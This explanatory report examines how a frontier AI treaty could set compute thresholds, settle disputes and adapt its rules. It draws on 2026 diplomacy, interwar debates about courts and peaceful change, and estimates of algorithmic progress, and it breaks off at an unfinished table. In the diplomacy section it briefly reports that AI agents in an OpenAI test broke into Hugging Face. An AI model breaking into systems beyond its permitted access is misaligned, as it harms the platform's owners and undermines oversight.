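# International treaty design for frontier AI: rule-making, adjudication and adaptability

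## What a frontier AI treaty must decide, and what exists so far

Under a frontier AI treaty, states would accept limits on the development of the most capable AI systems, or at least common duties concerning it. "Frontier" refers to whichever systems lead at a given time. No such treaty was in force in late November 2026. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a system may become.

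Researchers have written full draft treaties, about twenty governments have signed a declaration, and the United States and China have begun to talk. All of these efforts face the same difficulty because AI systems change within months, while states usually want a treaty to stay as they signed it. Much of the design work therefore concerns how the rules could change after signature, and which states would gain if the rules stayed fixed.

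### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent normally comes in stages. Negotiators agree on a text and governments sign it. After signing, a state must not undermine the treaty's purpose, but for most important treaties it is not yet bound by the duties in the text. It commits itself to those duties through a formal act called ratification, usually after approval at home. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it. The treaty then enters into force on the terms in its text, often once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

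Amending a treaty also requires consent, because an amendment is a new agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that codifies these rules, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, unless the original treaty provides otherwise. That party keeps its old duties while the others take on new ones. Many treaties can still work this way. A cap on AI training might not, because a state with large data centres could reject a lower cap and keep training at the old level. The others may then refuse to lower the cap without that state, which can block the change or demand concessions for its agreement.

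Negotiators can plan for this by writing an easier procedure for making changes into the original text. States consent to that procedure once, and later changes then don't need every state's approval.

### Two drafts and the limits in them

Two detailed drafts show what a strict treaty might contain. Both have links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the "book draft", appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, that the text is an illustration, and that its numbers are their best guesses. The draft would set up an international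 agency to halt progress towards superintelligence, modelled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The "report draft" is the example agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join over time. The agreement aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely, while people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist and present the agreement as something to work towards.

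Both drafts rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A training threshold is an amount of compute above which a treaty prohibits or monitors training. The report draft sets two thresholds, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller runs unregulated. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so developers had already passed the proposed limit when the draft came out.

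Compute appeals to treaty designers because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can hope to find. Both drafts therefore also set a hardware limit, which requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about half a million dollars in 2025. The book draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but little more than a week to reach 10^22. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so both would take longer, but the hardware limit still protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one.

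Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They also expect algorithms and data to improve, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when an agreement takes effect will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same compute today. They therefore allow the thresholds to be changed during negotiations and afterwards.

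### Making a rule, applying it and judging a dispute

A treaty of this kind has to assign three jobs, and it need not give them to the same people.

Rule-making means changing the rules for future cases. Negotiators who set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP make a rule, and so does anyone who later lowers it to 10^23. Under the book draft, the head of the agency's secretariat could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it.

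Application is the daily work of putting a rule into effect without changing it. To apply the ceiling, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, compare the count with what the owner declared, and try to establish whether the machines are training a new model or running an existing one.

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by applying existing rules to facts. Suppose the inspectors report that a developer carried out a run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. The developer's government replies that an 8-bit operation is half the work of a 16-bit one, so the run amounts to 0.6 × 10^24 and stays under the ceiling. The book draft's definition uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. A tribunal applying that definition would count 1.2 × 10^24 and find a violation, without having to judge whether the ceiling was sensible.

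A standing tribunal is a permanent body to which parties can bring such disputes without a new agreement each time. A tribunal confined to adjudication could not lower the ceiling, even if better algorithms had made it far too generous since the treaty was signed. In practice, adjudication is harder to separate from rule-making. If the negotiators had forgotten to mention numerical precision, the judges would have had to choose a way of counting, and developers everywhere would have treated that choice much like a new rule.

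### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The broadest diplomatic move of the year came on 21 September, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, published by the Finnish presidency as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, according to the presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not joined at that point, though the list remained open.

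The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask United Nations members only to "explore" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as worded in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Setting standards is rule-making and verification is part of applying rules, but the passage gives the institution no power to judge disputes. The appeal is not binding. The Hindustan Times pointed out that it creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate both. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees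 nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He would rather the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws. Slow negotiation is also a reason not to write fixed numerical thresholds into a treaty, because the models those thresholds were chosen for will no longer be the most advanced when the treaty enters into force.

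In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two forums: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others exchange views. Neither can make rules that bind a state. The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. The brief warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a summary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. In the same week, Aguirre reports, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" in November, according to VOA's *US, China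 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A global treaty that included the United States was therefore a remote prospect in late 2026.

Talks between Washington and Beijing got somewhat further. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed on a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and they had held a first session by late September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China called it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Both governments promised another exchange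 by the end of November.

Even an incident channel needs a rule about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the US and China would each first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in the same article that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

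The November exchange produced an oral understanding about military use of AI, according to public accounts. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. A day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported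 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding does not limit training. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Advantages that a treaty might lock in

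The American and Chinese governments were quarrelling about chips as their presidents prepared to meet in Shenzhen. An export control is a national rule that forbids sellers to supply listed goods to certain foreign buyers without a licence. AsiaOne reports that, under the American controls, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department added restrictions on remote access, which apply to Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Global Times, but the United States could make the rule without their consent and can drop it alone. If a treaty made the same restrictions shared obligations, all the parties would have a say in changing them.

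Export controls are one part of access arrangements, the rules and practices that determine who can obtain AI chips, models, model weights (the trained parameters) and the benefits they bring. States want different things from these arrangements. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. A government that wants to keep as large a lead as possible might welcome a treaty that preserved it. Governments without a lead have the opposite concern, and the Norwegian prime minister's office stressed that gaps between countries in access to AI's benefits must not widen, according to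 A News.

This section gives background for the claim that a treaty with a standing tribunal but fixed rules would entrench the capabilities and access that states hold when they sign it. A treaty has fixed rules if its obligations can change only through a new agreement that all, or nearly all, parties must accept. Entrenchment means making an existing distribution of capability, access or votes harder to change than it would be without the treaty.

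By that definition, inequality alone is not entrenchment. Chinese developers already have worse access to chips than American ones, and a treaty that left this unchanged would not entrench the inequality. A treaty would entrench it by closing a route through which Chinese developers might have caught up, for instance by restricting the domestic chip industry that, in Bessent's account, China is trying to build. A treaty can also narrow the gap. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal, since a ceiling on training stops the leader while those behind can still advance until they reach it.

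## The argument that courts without a lawmaker protect the status quo

A state that wanted a different training ceiling would have nothing to argue before a tribunal that could only apply the existing one. Lawyers and political thinkers studied this general problem between the two world wars, when states disputed the borders, arms limits and payments set by the peace treaties that followed the First World War. The victors had also founded the League of Nations, whose members promised in Article 10 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, to preserve one another's territory against outside aggression. From 1922 a Permanent Court of International Justice heard disputes in The Hague. But no body could revise the peace treaties over the objection of a state that gained from them. By the 1930s scholars called what was missing "peaceful change", meaning a way to alter an international order, or large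 parts of it, without war.

### Critics and defenders of courts

The best-known criticism comes from the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr, in *The Twenty Years' Crisis, 1919-1939*, published in September 1939. Carr thought law was the product of a political order and could be no stronger than that order. Judges can settle a dispute between states that accept the law and disagree about what it requires, but they have no power to change the law for a state that rejects it. Carr therefore called finding methods of peaceful change "the fundamental problem of international morality and of international politics". He took labour disputes as his model, because workers and employers had learned to bargain over new terms, under the threat of a strike, and did not expect a judge to rewrite the contract.

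In *イギリスにおける動態的国際秩序思考(⚒・完)*, a study of British ideas about a changing international order, the Japanese legal scholar 西 (2017) argues that Carr was largely repeating a criticism that international lawyers had already made among themselves. Carr nonetheless has a reputation as an outsider who attacked the lawyers.

Hans Morgenthau was one of those lawyers before he became a founder of American realism, the school that explains relations between states mainly by their power. In his 1929 doctoral thesis, he examined which disputes states can send to a court. He found no test that could sort them in advance, because each state decides for itself what it considers vital. In his account, courts fail when a dispute is the visible part of a "tension", a wider conflict over how states should share power. He later compared a tension to an iceberg, of which judges can rule only on the part above the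 water.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen nevertheless wanted to start with a court. In *Peace Through Law* (1944), he blamed part of the League's failure on its founders' decision to put a political council at its centre. He proposed a new league built around a court to which every member would have to answer, with a council of the great powers to enforce its judgments. According to the website E-International Relations, Kelsen wanted to create the judiciary first, then administrative agencies to carry out the law, and finally a legislature. He argued partly from history, since in his view societies had courts long before parliaments. He also thought a court was the most that governments might accept. States that would never submit to a world parliament had been sending disputes to arbitrators for decades.

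Hersch Lauterpacht, who later became an international judge, argued in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) that courts can decide every dispute between states, however political, and that judges could keep developing the law as they did so. He knew that any legal system has to balance stability against change, but he advised his readers not to emphasize peaceful change.

### The argument in seven statements

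Carr and Morgenthau wrote as historians and theorists and did not number their premises. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A court decides disputes by applying the rules in force.
2. Those rules record the bargain that states struck when they made them, and so the power they held at the time.
3. Power and needs shift afterwards.
4. A state that wants different rules has no legal claim to bring, because the existing rules do not entitle it to what it wants.
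5. Nobody else can change the rules unless the states that gain from them agree.
6. A court that every party must answer to therefore enforces the old bargain against states that have outgrown it.
7. Without the court, those states would find the bargain easier to change.

The first six statements are enough to describe what such a court does. The charge of entrenchment also needs the seventh, because it depends on a comparison with what would happen otherwise. People who make the charge usually don't argue for the seventh statement, which is the weakest.

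### Judges make law too, within limits

Courts do more than apply existing rules, because treaties and customs do not cover every case and a judge must respond to the gaps. One option is to declare a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), meaning that the law gives no answer. Lauterpacht held that international law forbids judges to do this, and claimed that the ban is among the least disputable rules in the field. Stone quotes that claim in *Non Liquet and the Function of Law in the International Community*, which he wrote as a reply to Lauterpacht.

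If judges must decide a case even where the law has a gap, how they fill the gap matters a good deal. Kelsen presumed that a state may do whatever the law does not forbid, so a complaint with no rule behind it fails and the status quo stands. Lauterpacht wanted judges to reason from general principles, analogies with private law and the needs of the international community. Judges who do that are making law, whether or not they admit it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that judges can hardly avoid making law, because once a court has the authority to decide that someone broke a rule, others have to treat its decisions as authority on what the rule is.

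In the law of the sea, a smaller state once obtained a new rule against a larger one through a court. In 1951 the International Court of Justice let Norway measure its fishing waters from straight lines between the outer points of its coast. Britain, whose trawlers lost access, had wanted lines that followed the shore much more closely. Seven years later, governments wrote the Norwegian method into a general convention.

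Such openings are rare, and judges do not always use them. In a 1996 opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly, the same court could not say whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Judges also have to wait for a case, and they need a gap to fill or a vague word to interpret. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is precise, although the words around it may be open to interpretation. The parties to a case can authorise the court to set the rules aside and decide by what is fair, but the state that gains from the rule has to agree, and no pair of states has ever given the court this authority.

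In international law generally, courts therefore do more than apply existing rules, but they would do little more than that under a treaty whose main limits are numbers.

### Old bargains and new power

The idea that legal rules record the power of their makers was familiar on the left before Morgenthau took it up. 西 (2016), in *連盟期の国際秩序構想におけるモーゲンソー政治的紛争論の意義 (4・完)*, a study of Morgenthau's theory of political disputes, points out that this idea fits well with Marxist thought, in which law expresses the interests of the dominant class. When power shifts but the law does not, states that defend the law come into conflict with states that want it to reflect the new balance of power. The study also compares Morgenthau's theory with the work of the labour lawyer Hugo Sinzheimer, so the conflict between workers and employers is relevant to Morgenthau's thinking as well as Carr's.

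A dispute between France and Switzerland follows this pattern closely. After Napoleon's defeat, the peace settlement of 1815 and 1816 kept customs posts back from the border around Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the countryside on the other side. After the First World War, when France was among the victors, the Treaty of Versailles described this arrangement as out of keeping with present conditions. In 1923 France moved its customs line up to the border, and the two governments then took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

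In 1932 the judges held, by six votes to five, that the free zones still existed and that France had to pull back its customs posts. France argued that circumstances had changed since 1815, but it could not show that the changes affected the reasons for creating the zones. The court also declined to design a new customs regime for the region, because weighing economic interests was not a job for judges. Although France had grown stronger and its needs had changed, the court held it to the text of a settlement made when it was weak.

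Other rules fit the description less well. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* reports Morgenthau's view that many international rules are "so vague and ambiguous and so qualified by conditions and reservations" that states keep great freedom of action. A court applying such a rule has no clear bargain to enforce. Many treaties, such as those on exchanging mail, also rest more on convenience than on power, and a shift in the balance of power rarely leads anyone to demand their revision. The claim is strongest for rules that divide something scarce, such as territory, or that decide who may arm.

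Nobody in this debate denied that power shifts. Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and in 1935 Germany openly reintroduced conscription. The argument leaves out that some rules slow the shift. An arms limit does this as long as the state obeys it, because it holds down the power the state could later use to demand better terms. A border treaty does this much less. Limits on AI training would resemble the arms limit, so the worry that courts will preserve old bargains is more serious for them than for most of the treaties Carr had in mind.

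### Wanting new rules is not a legal claim

The defenders of courts conceded more on this point than it seems. Kelsen accepted that a state which demands more than the law gives it will lose. He denied only that this makes the dispute unfit for judges, because they decide the claim by rejecting it, and a law that one side finds unsatisfactory is still the law. Carr and Morgenthau were asking what happens after the judgment. If the loser still wants what it asked for, and has grown strong enough to take it, the conflict continues even though the lawsuit is over.

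Although the two camps disagreed about what it means to settle a dispute, they agreed on who wins in court, which is what matters in determining which states gain from fixed rules.

States that defend an old bargain have a further advantage, because they can usually point to a text. When Germany and Austria planned a customs union in 1931, the governments that opposed it could cite Austria's 1922 promise, made in return for international loans, to do nothing that would compromise its economic independence. The Permanent Court found the plan incompatible with that promise by eight votes to seven. Austria and Germany could offer a different reading of the promise, but the judges could not weigh their real grievance, which was that the whole post-war settlement treated them unfairly.

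International law has one doctrine that responds to changed circumstances. Under *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), a state may escape a treaty if the circumstances on which the parties based their consent have changed fundamentally. Lauterpacht wanted courts to apply the doctrine, so that a state could not simply declare itself released. Courts have been very reluctant to do so. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea from Iceland in 1973 over fishing limits and from Hungary in 1997 over a dam project on the Danube. Even a successful plea only ends or suspends an obligation. Judges cannot use the doctrine to write the new rule the state would have preferred, so it helps a government that wants to be free of a limit but not one that wants a tighter limit on others.

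### The missing rule of change

Hart's vocabulary helps to say what is absent. He imagined a society with nothing but rules of conduct, such as bans on theft and violence. It would have no way to settle doubts about whether someone had broken a rule, and no way to alter the rules on purpose, so that they could only drift as habits drifted. Developed legal systems add what he called secondary rules, which are rules about the other rules. Rules of adjudication give certain people the power to decide with authority whether someone has broken a rule, and lay down the procedure. Rules of change give certain people the power to introduce new rules and remove old ones. (He also described a rule of recognition, by which officials identify what counts as law.)

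A legal order with a court and no legislature can still have rules of change. Hart counted the rules that let people make contracts and wills as rules of change, because people use them to alter their own legal position. States do the same when they make and amend treaties. International law has therefore always had a rule of change, but it requires the consent of the states that the change will bind. Carr and Morgenthau found that international law lacked a rule of change that works without the consent of the state that benefits from the existing law.

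Early drafts of the League of Nations Covenant by the American president, Woodrow Wilson, combined a guarantee of members' territory with a procedure for moving borders later, if three quarters of the delegates judged it necessary and the peoples concerned agreed. Other negotiators feared that this would keep every border in doubt, and the final text separated the two ideas. Article 10 kept the guarantee as a firm duty. All that remained of the procedure was Article 19, which allowed the League's Assembly, where every member had a seat, to advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable" and to consider international conditions that might endanger peace if they continued.

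In 1920 Bolivia became the first state to invoke Article 19, asking the League to help it revise a 1904 treaty with Chile. In that treaty Bolivia had accepted the loss of its entire coast, which Chile had conquered a generation earlier. A committee of three jurists replied the next year that the Assembly could not modify any treaty, because only the states that had made a treaty could do that. The Assembly could give advice, but only where conditions had changed so radically that nobody could reasonably apply the treaty any more, or where conditions endangered peace. Chile was applying the 1904 treaty without difficulty. In 1929 China raised its unequal treaties with foreign powers, and the Assembly passed a resolution confirming that a member could put such a question on the agenda. The Assembly never gave advice under Article 19.

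Several weaknesses in the text contributed. The Assembly normally needed unanimity, so on the usual reading a state that gained from a treaty could veto advice to reconsider it. Even unanimous advice would not have been binding. The word "inapplicable" suited treaties that had broken down, but most complaints were about treaties that worked as the victors had intended.

The larger obstacle was political, and better drafting would not have removed it. Quincy Wright, a professor at Chicago who supported the League, argued that states would consider concessions only once they felt secure, so collective protection against attack had to come first. Edwin Borchard of Yale replied, in effect, that this protection was the problem because it preserved arrangements that others resented. Frederick Dunn, in a 1937 study of peaceful change, thought the procedures then on offer would work only if states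 were more rational or less nationalistic than they were, in which case, he added, they would not need the procedures.

Governments did change parts of the settlement by agreement in these years. In 1932 Germany's creditors gave up most of what remained of its reparations, and in 1936 the powers let Turkey put troops back along the straits that connect the Black Sea with the Mediterranean. Turkey had asked politely, and Britain and France wanted its friendship at the time. The states that gained from the rules had to consent to any change, but they sometimes had reasons to do so.

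### Compared with what?

An old bargain may not last even if a court enforces it. Carr and Morgenthau expected rigid rules to break, and the events of their time gave them good reason to. Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League, and Italy followed in 1937. A court can preserve a bargain over the long run only if the losing states stay and obey, or if other states can make them. The Permanent Court could count on neither. States chose whether to accept its jurisdiction in advance, and many that accepted attached exceptions. Kelsen's plan would have fixed this by making jurisdiction compulsory and having the great powers enforce the court's decisions. But a council of great powers could not easily act against one of its own members, so his court would probably have bound small states more tightly than large ones.

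Whether the rules would change more easily without a court, or without a treaty at all, depends on which state wants the change. Where no rule applies, a strong or rising state can use its power to bargain for new terms or impose them. A fixed rule backed by a court limits that state's ability to do so and protects the state that would otherwise have to accept the new terms. Switzerland could not have forced France to move its customs posts in 1932, and it kept the zones because it had an old text and a court to interpret it.

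Peaceful change can also come at a weak state's expense, as it did at Munich. In September 1938 Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that Czechoslovakia would hand its largely German-speaking border regions to Germany, and no Czechoslovak representative took part in the talks. In the first edition of his book, Carr described the negotiations before Munich as the nearest approach in recent years to settling a major issue by peaceful change. Germany had occupied Prague six months before the book came out, and he dropped the passage from the 1946 edition. His underlying point about law and power can survive the example. But if demands succeed according to the strength of the state making them, weak states will often lose, and the term "peaceful change" can obscure that.

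A weak state that itself wants change may gain nothing from fixed rules, but it may fare no better without them. Bolivia went back to court in 2013, claiming that Chile had bound itself over the years to negotiate about access to the sea. It did not ask the judges to overturn the 1904 treaty, which would have been hopeless. The International Court rejected the claim in 2018 by twelve votes to three. Fixed rules did not help Bolivia, but Chile had taken the coast by war before any treaty confirmed the loss. Without the treaty, Bolivia would still have faced a stronger neighbour that saw no reason to give the coast back.

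## What fixed rules would freeze in frontier AI, and what they would not

Two treaties can be equally hard to amend and still have opposite effects on the gap between a strong party and a weak one. Some rules let every party build up to the same level, so a state that is behind can catch up without an amendment. Other rules set a separate limit for each party, so a state that caught up would be breaking the treaty. Past treaties on warships and nuclear weapons contain both types of rule, as do the draft AI treaties.

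### Five ways of writing a limit

If a leader holds 100 units of computing power and a follower holds 20, a treaty with a common ceiling might limit each to 100. The leader can then add nothing. A follower that doubles its stock every year has 40 units after one year and 80 after two, and reaches the ceiling about four months later. The gap of 80 units has closed, although the text has not changed and a tribunal may have enforced it throughout. The START treaty of 1991 used common ceilings, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

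The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain and Japan in a fixed ratio of 5:5:3, with 525,000 tons each for the first two and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. Under a 5:1 ratio, for example, the follower is held to 20 units while the leader has 100, even if it could acquire more. If the treaty fixes only the ratio and the leader grows to 200, the follower may grow to 40, and the gap doubles from 80 to 160.

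Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but settled for 60 in exchange for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought Japan would lose a building race against a much richer country. The ratio also limited the Americans, so whether it left Japan worse off depends on how many ships the United States would otherwise have built. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

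A freeze on stocks also keeps the gap, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 20. Scher and colleagues list the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) among the precedents for their report draft. In 1972 it froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers then, so it kept more, and the US Congress responded by asking that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

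The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which had carried out its first test in October 1964. No other party may have nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

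An AI treaty modeled on the NPT might put no limit on states that held 50 units before a certain date and permanently keep every other state below 50. A state in the first group could then grow to 200 or 1,000 units. The NPT obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment.

Grandfathering exempts things that existed before a rule took effect. The Washington treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons but let Britain keep HMS *Hood*, which displaced 41,200. If an AI treaty set a common ceiling of 50 units and exempted chips already installed, a leading country with 100 units would keep them all, while a follower could rise to 50. The leader's advantage would last as long as the exempted equipment did. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the leader would have to come down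 to 50 fairly soon. A trained model, however, does not wear out, because its weights are a file that the owner can copy as often as it likes.

### What a limit on training runs leaves out

The report draft's main rule sets a common ceiling on the computing power used in each training run, not on a state's total computing power. DeepSeek had already trained a model above 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared, so the same limit would constrain American and Chinese developers from the first day.

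The leader might lose much of its advantage this way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a state outside an agreement that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, which would put it "on roughly equal footing with the leading signatories". Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. A follower that can buy the chips could therefore reach the limit quickly.

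States limited to equal training runs would still be unequal in other ways. A leader with five times as many chips could carry out five times as many runs at the ceiling and keep the best result. It could also serve more users, or let its models work longer on each problem. Developers already improve finished models' answers by having them "reason" at length before replying. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it possible that such methods may raise capabilities to dangerous levels, which might make it necessary to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett works at MIRI and is one of the report draft's writers. The draft allows people to keep running existing models and sets no fixed limit on the computing power they may use for this. The state with the most chips would therefore keep this advantage.

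The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s left a similar gap by not limiting the number of cruisers, and the signatories competed to build them until they agreed on limits in 1930.

### How a fixed number drifts

A limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute by changing the network design, the training procedure or the data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

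If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, it will fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, and an unchanged ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would still permit it.

To hold the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous value every year. The report draft's monitoring threshold is 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of its ban threshold, so the falling ban threshold would reach it after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, this would take 2.6 years. After that, the parties would have to ban runs that are too small for the draft to regulate at present.

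The limit on hardware would fail at about the same time. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues assume that such a group needs two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same group could train an equally capable model in 81 days after two years of progress. Once the compute needed has fallen to 10^22 FLOP, it could do so in about a week. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

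A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow the growth of AI capabilities but not stop it. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A ceiling would end that growth, but developers could still make gains through better algorithms and data. Finke likewise expects that a compute limit would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use.

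### How fast algorithms improve

The factor of 3 goes back to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates and reports theirs as the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. A second estimate in the same comparison uses the falling prices of models whose weights anyone can download. The price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training them.

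A newer estimate is higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in the same generation shared algorithms and data, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Following the models with the best algorithms instead gives a factor of about 9.

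The figure of 6 is very uncertain, because the three Llama generations separately give factors of roughly 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues found the result for the newest generation suspicious but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year. At 60, a ban threshold lowered to hold capability constant would reach the monitoring threshold in little more than a year.

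Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that one rate of algorithmic progress applies to all developers. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that most innovations save little compute. The big exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grew with scale. The older design it replaced needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and by far less for developers with little compute.

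The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and included no methods invented after 2023, so applying the result to frontier AI is a long extrapolation. But if the result holds, a ceiling on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the capabilities possible under that ceiling would grow more slowly than the other estimates suggest.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | What 10^24 FLOP would match after five years, in today's FLOP | Years until a ban that holds capability constant reaches 10^22 |
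|---|---|---|---|
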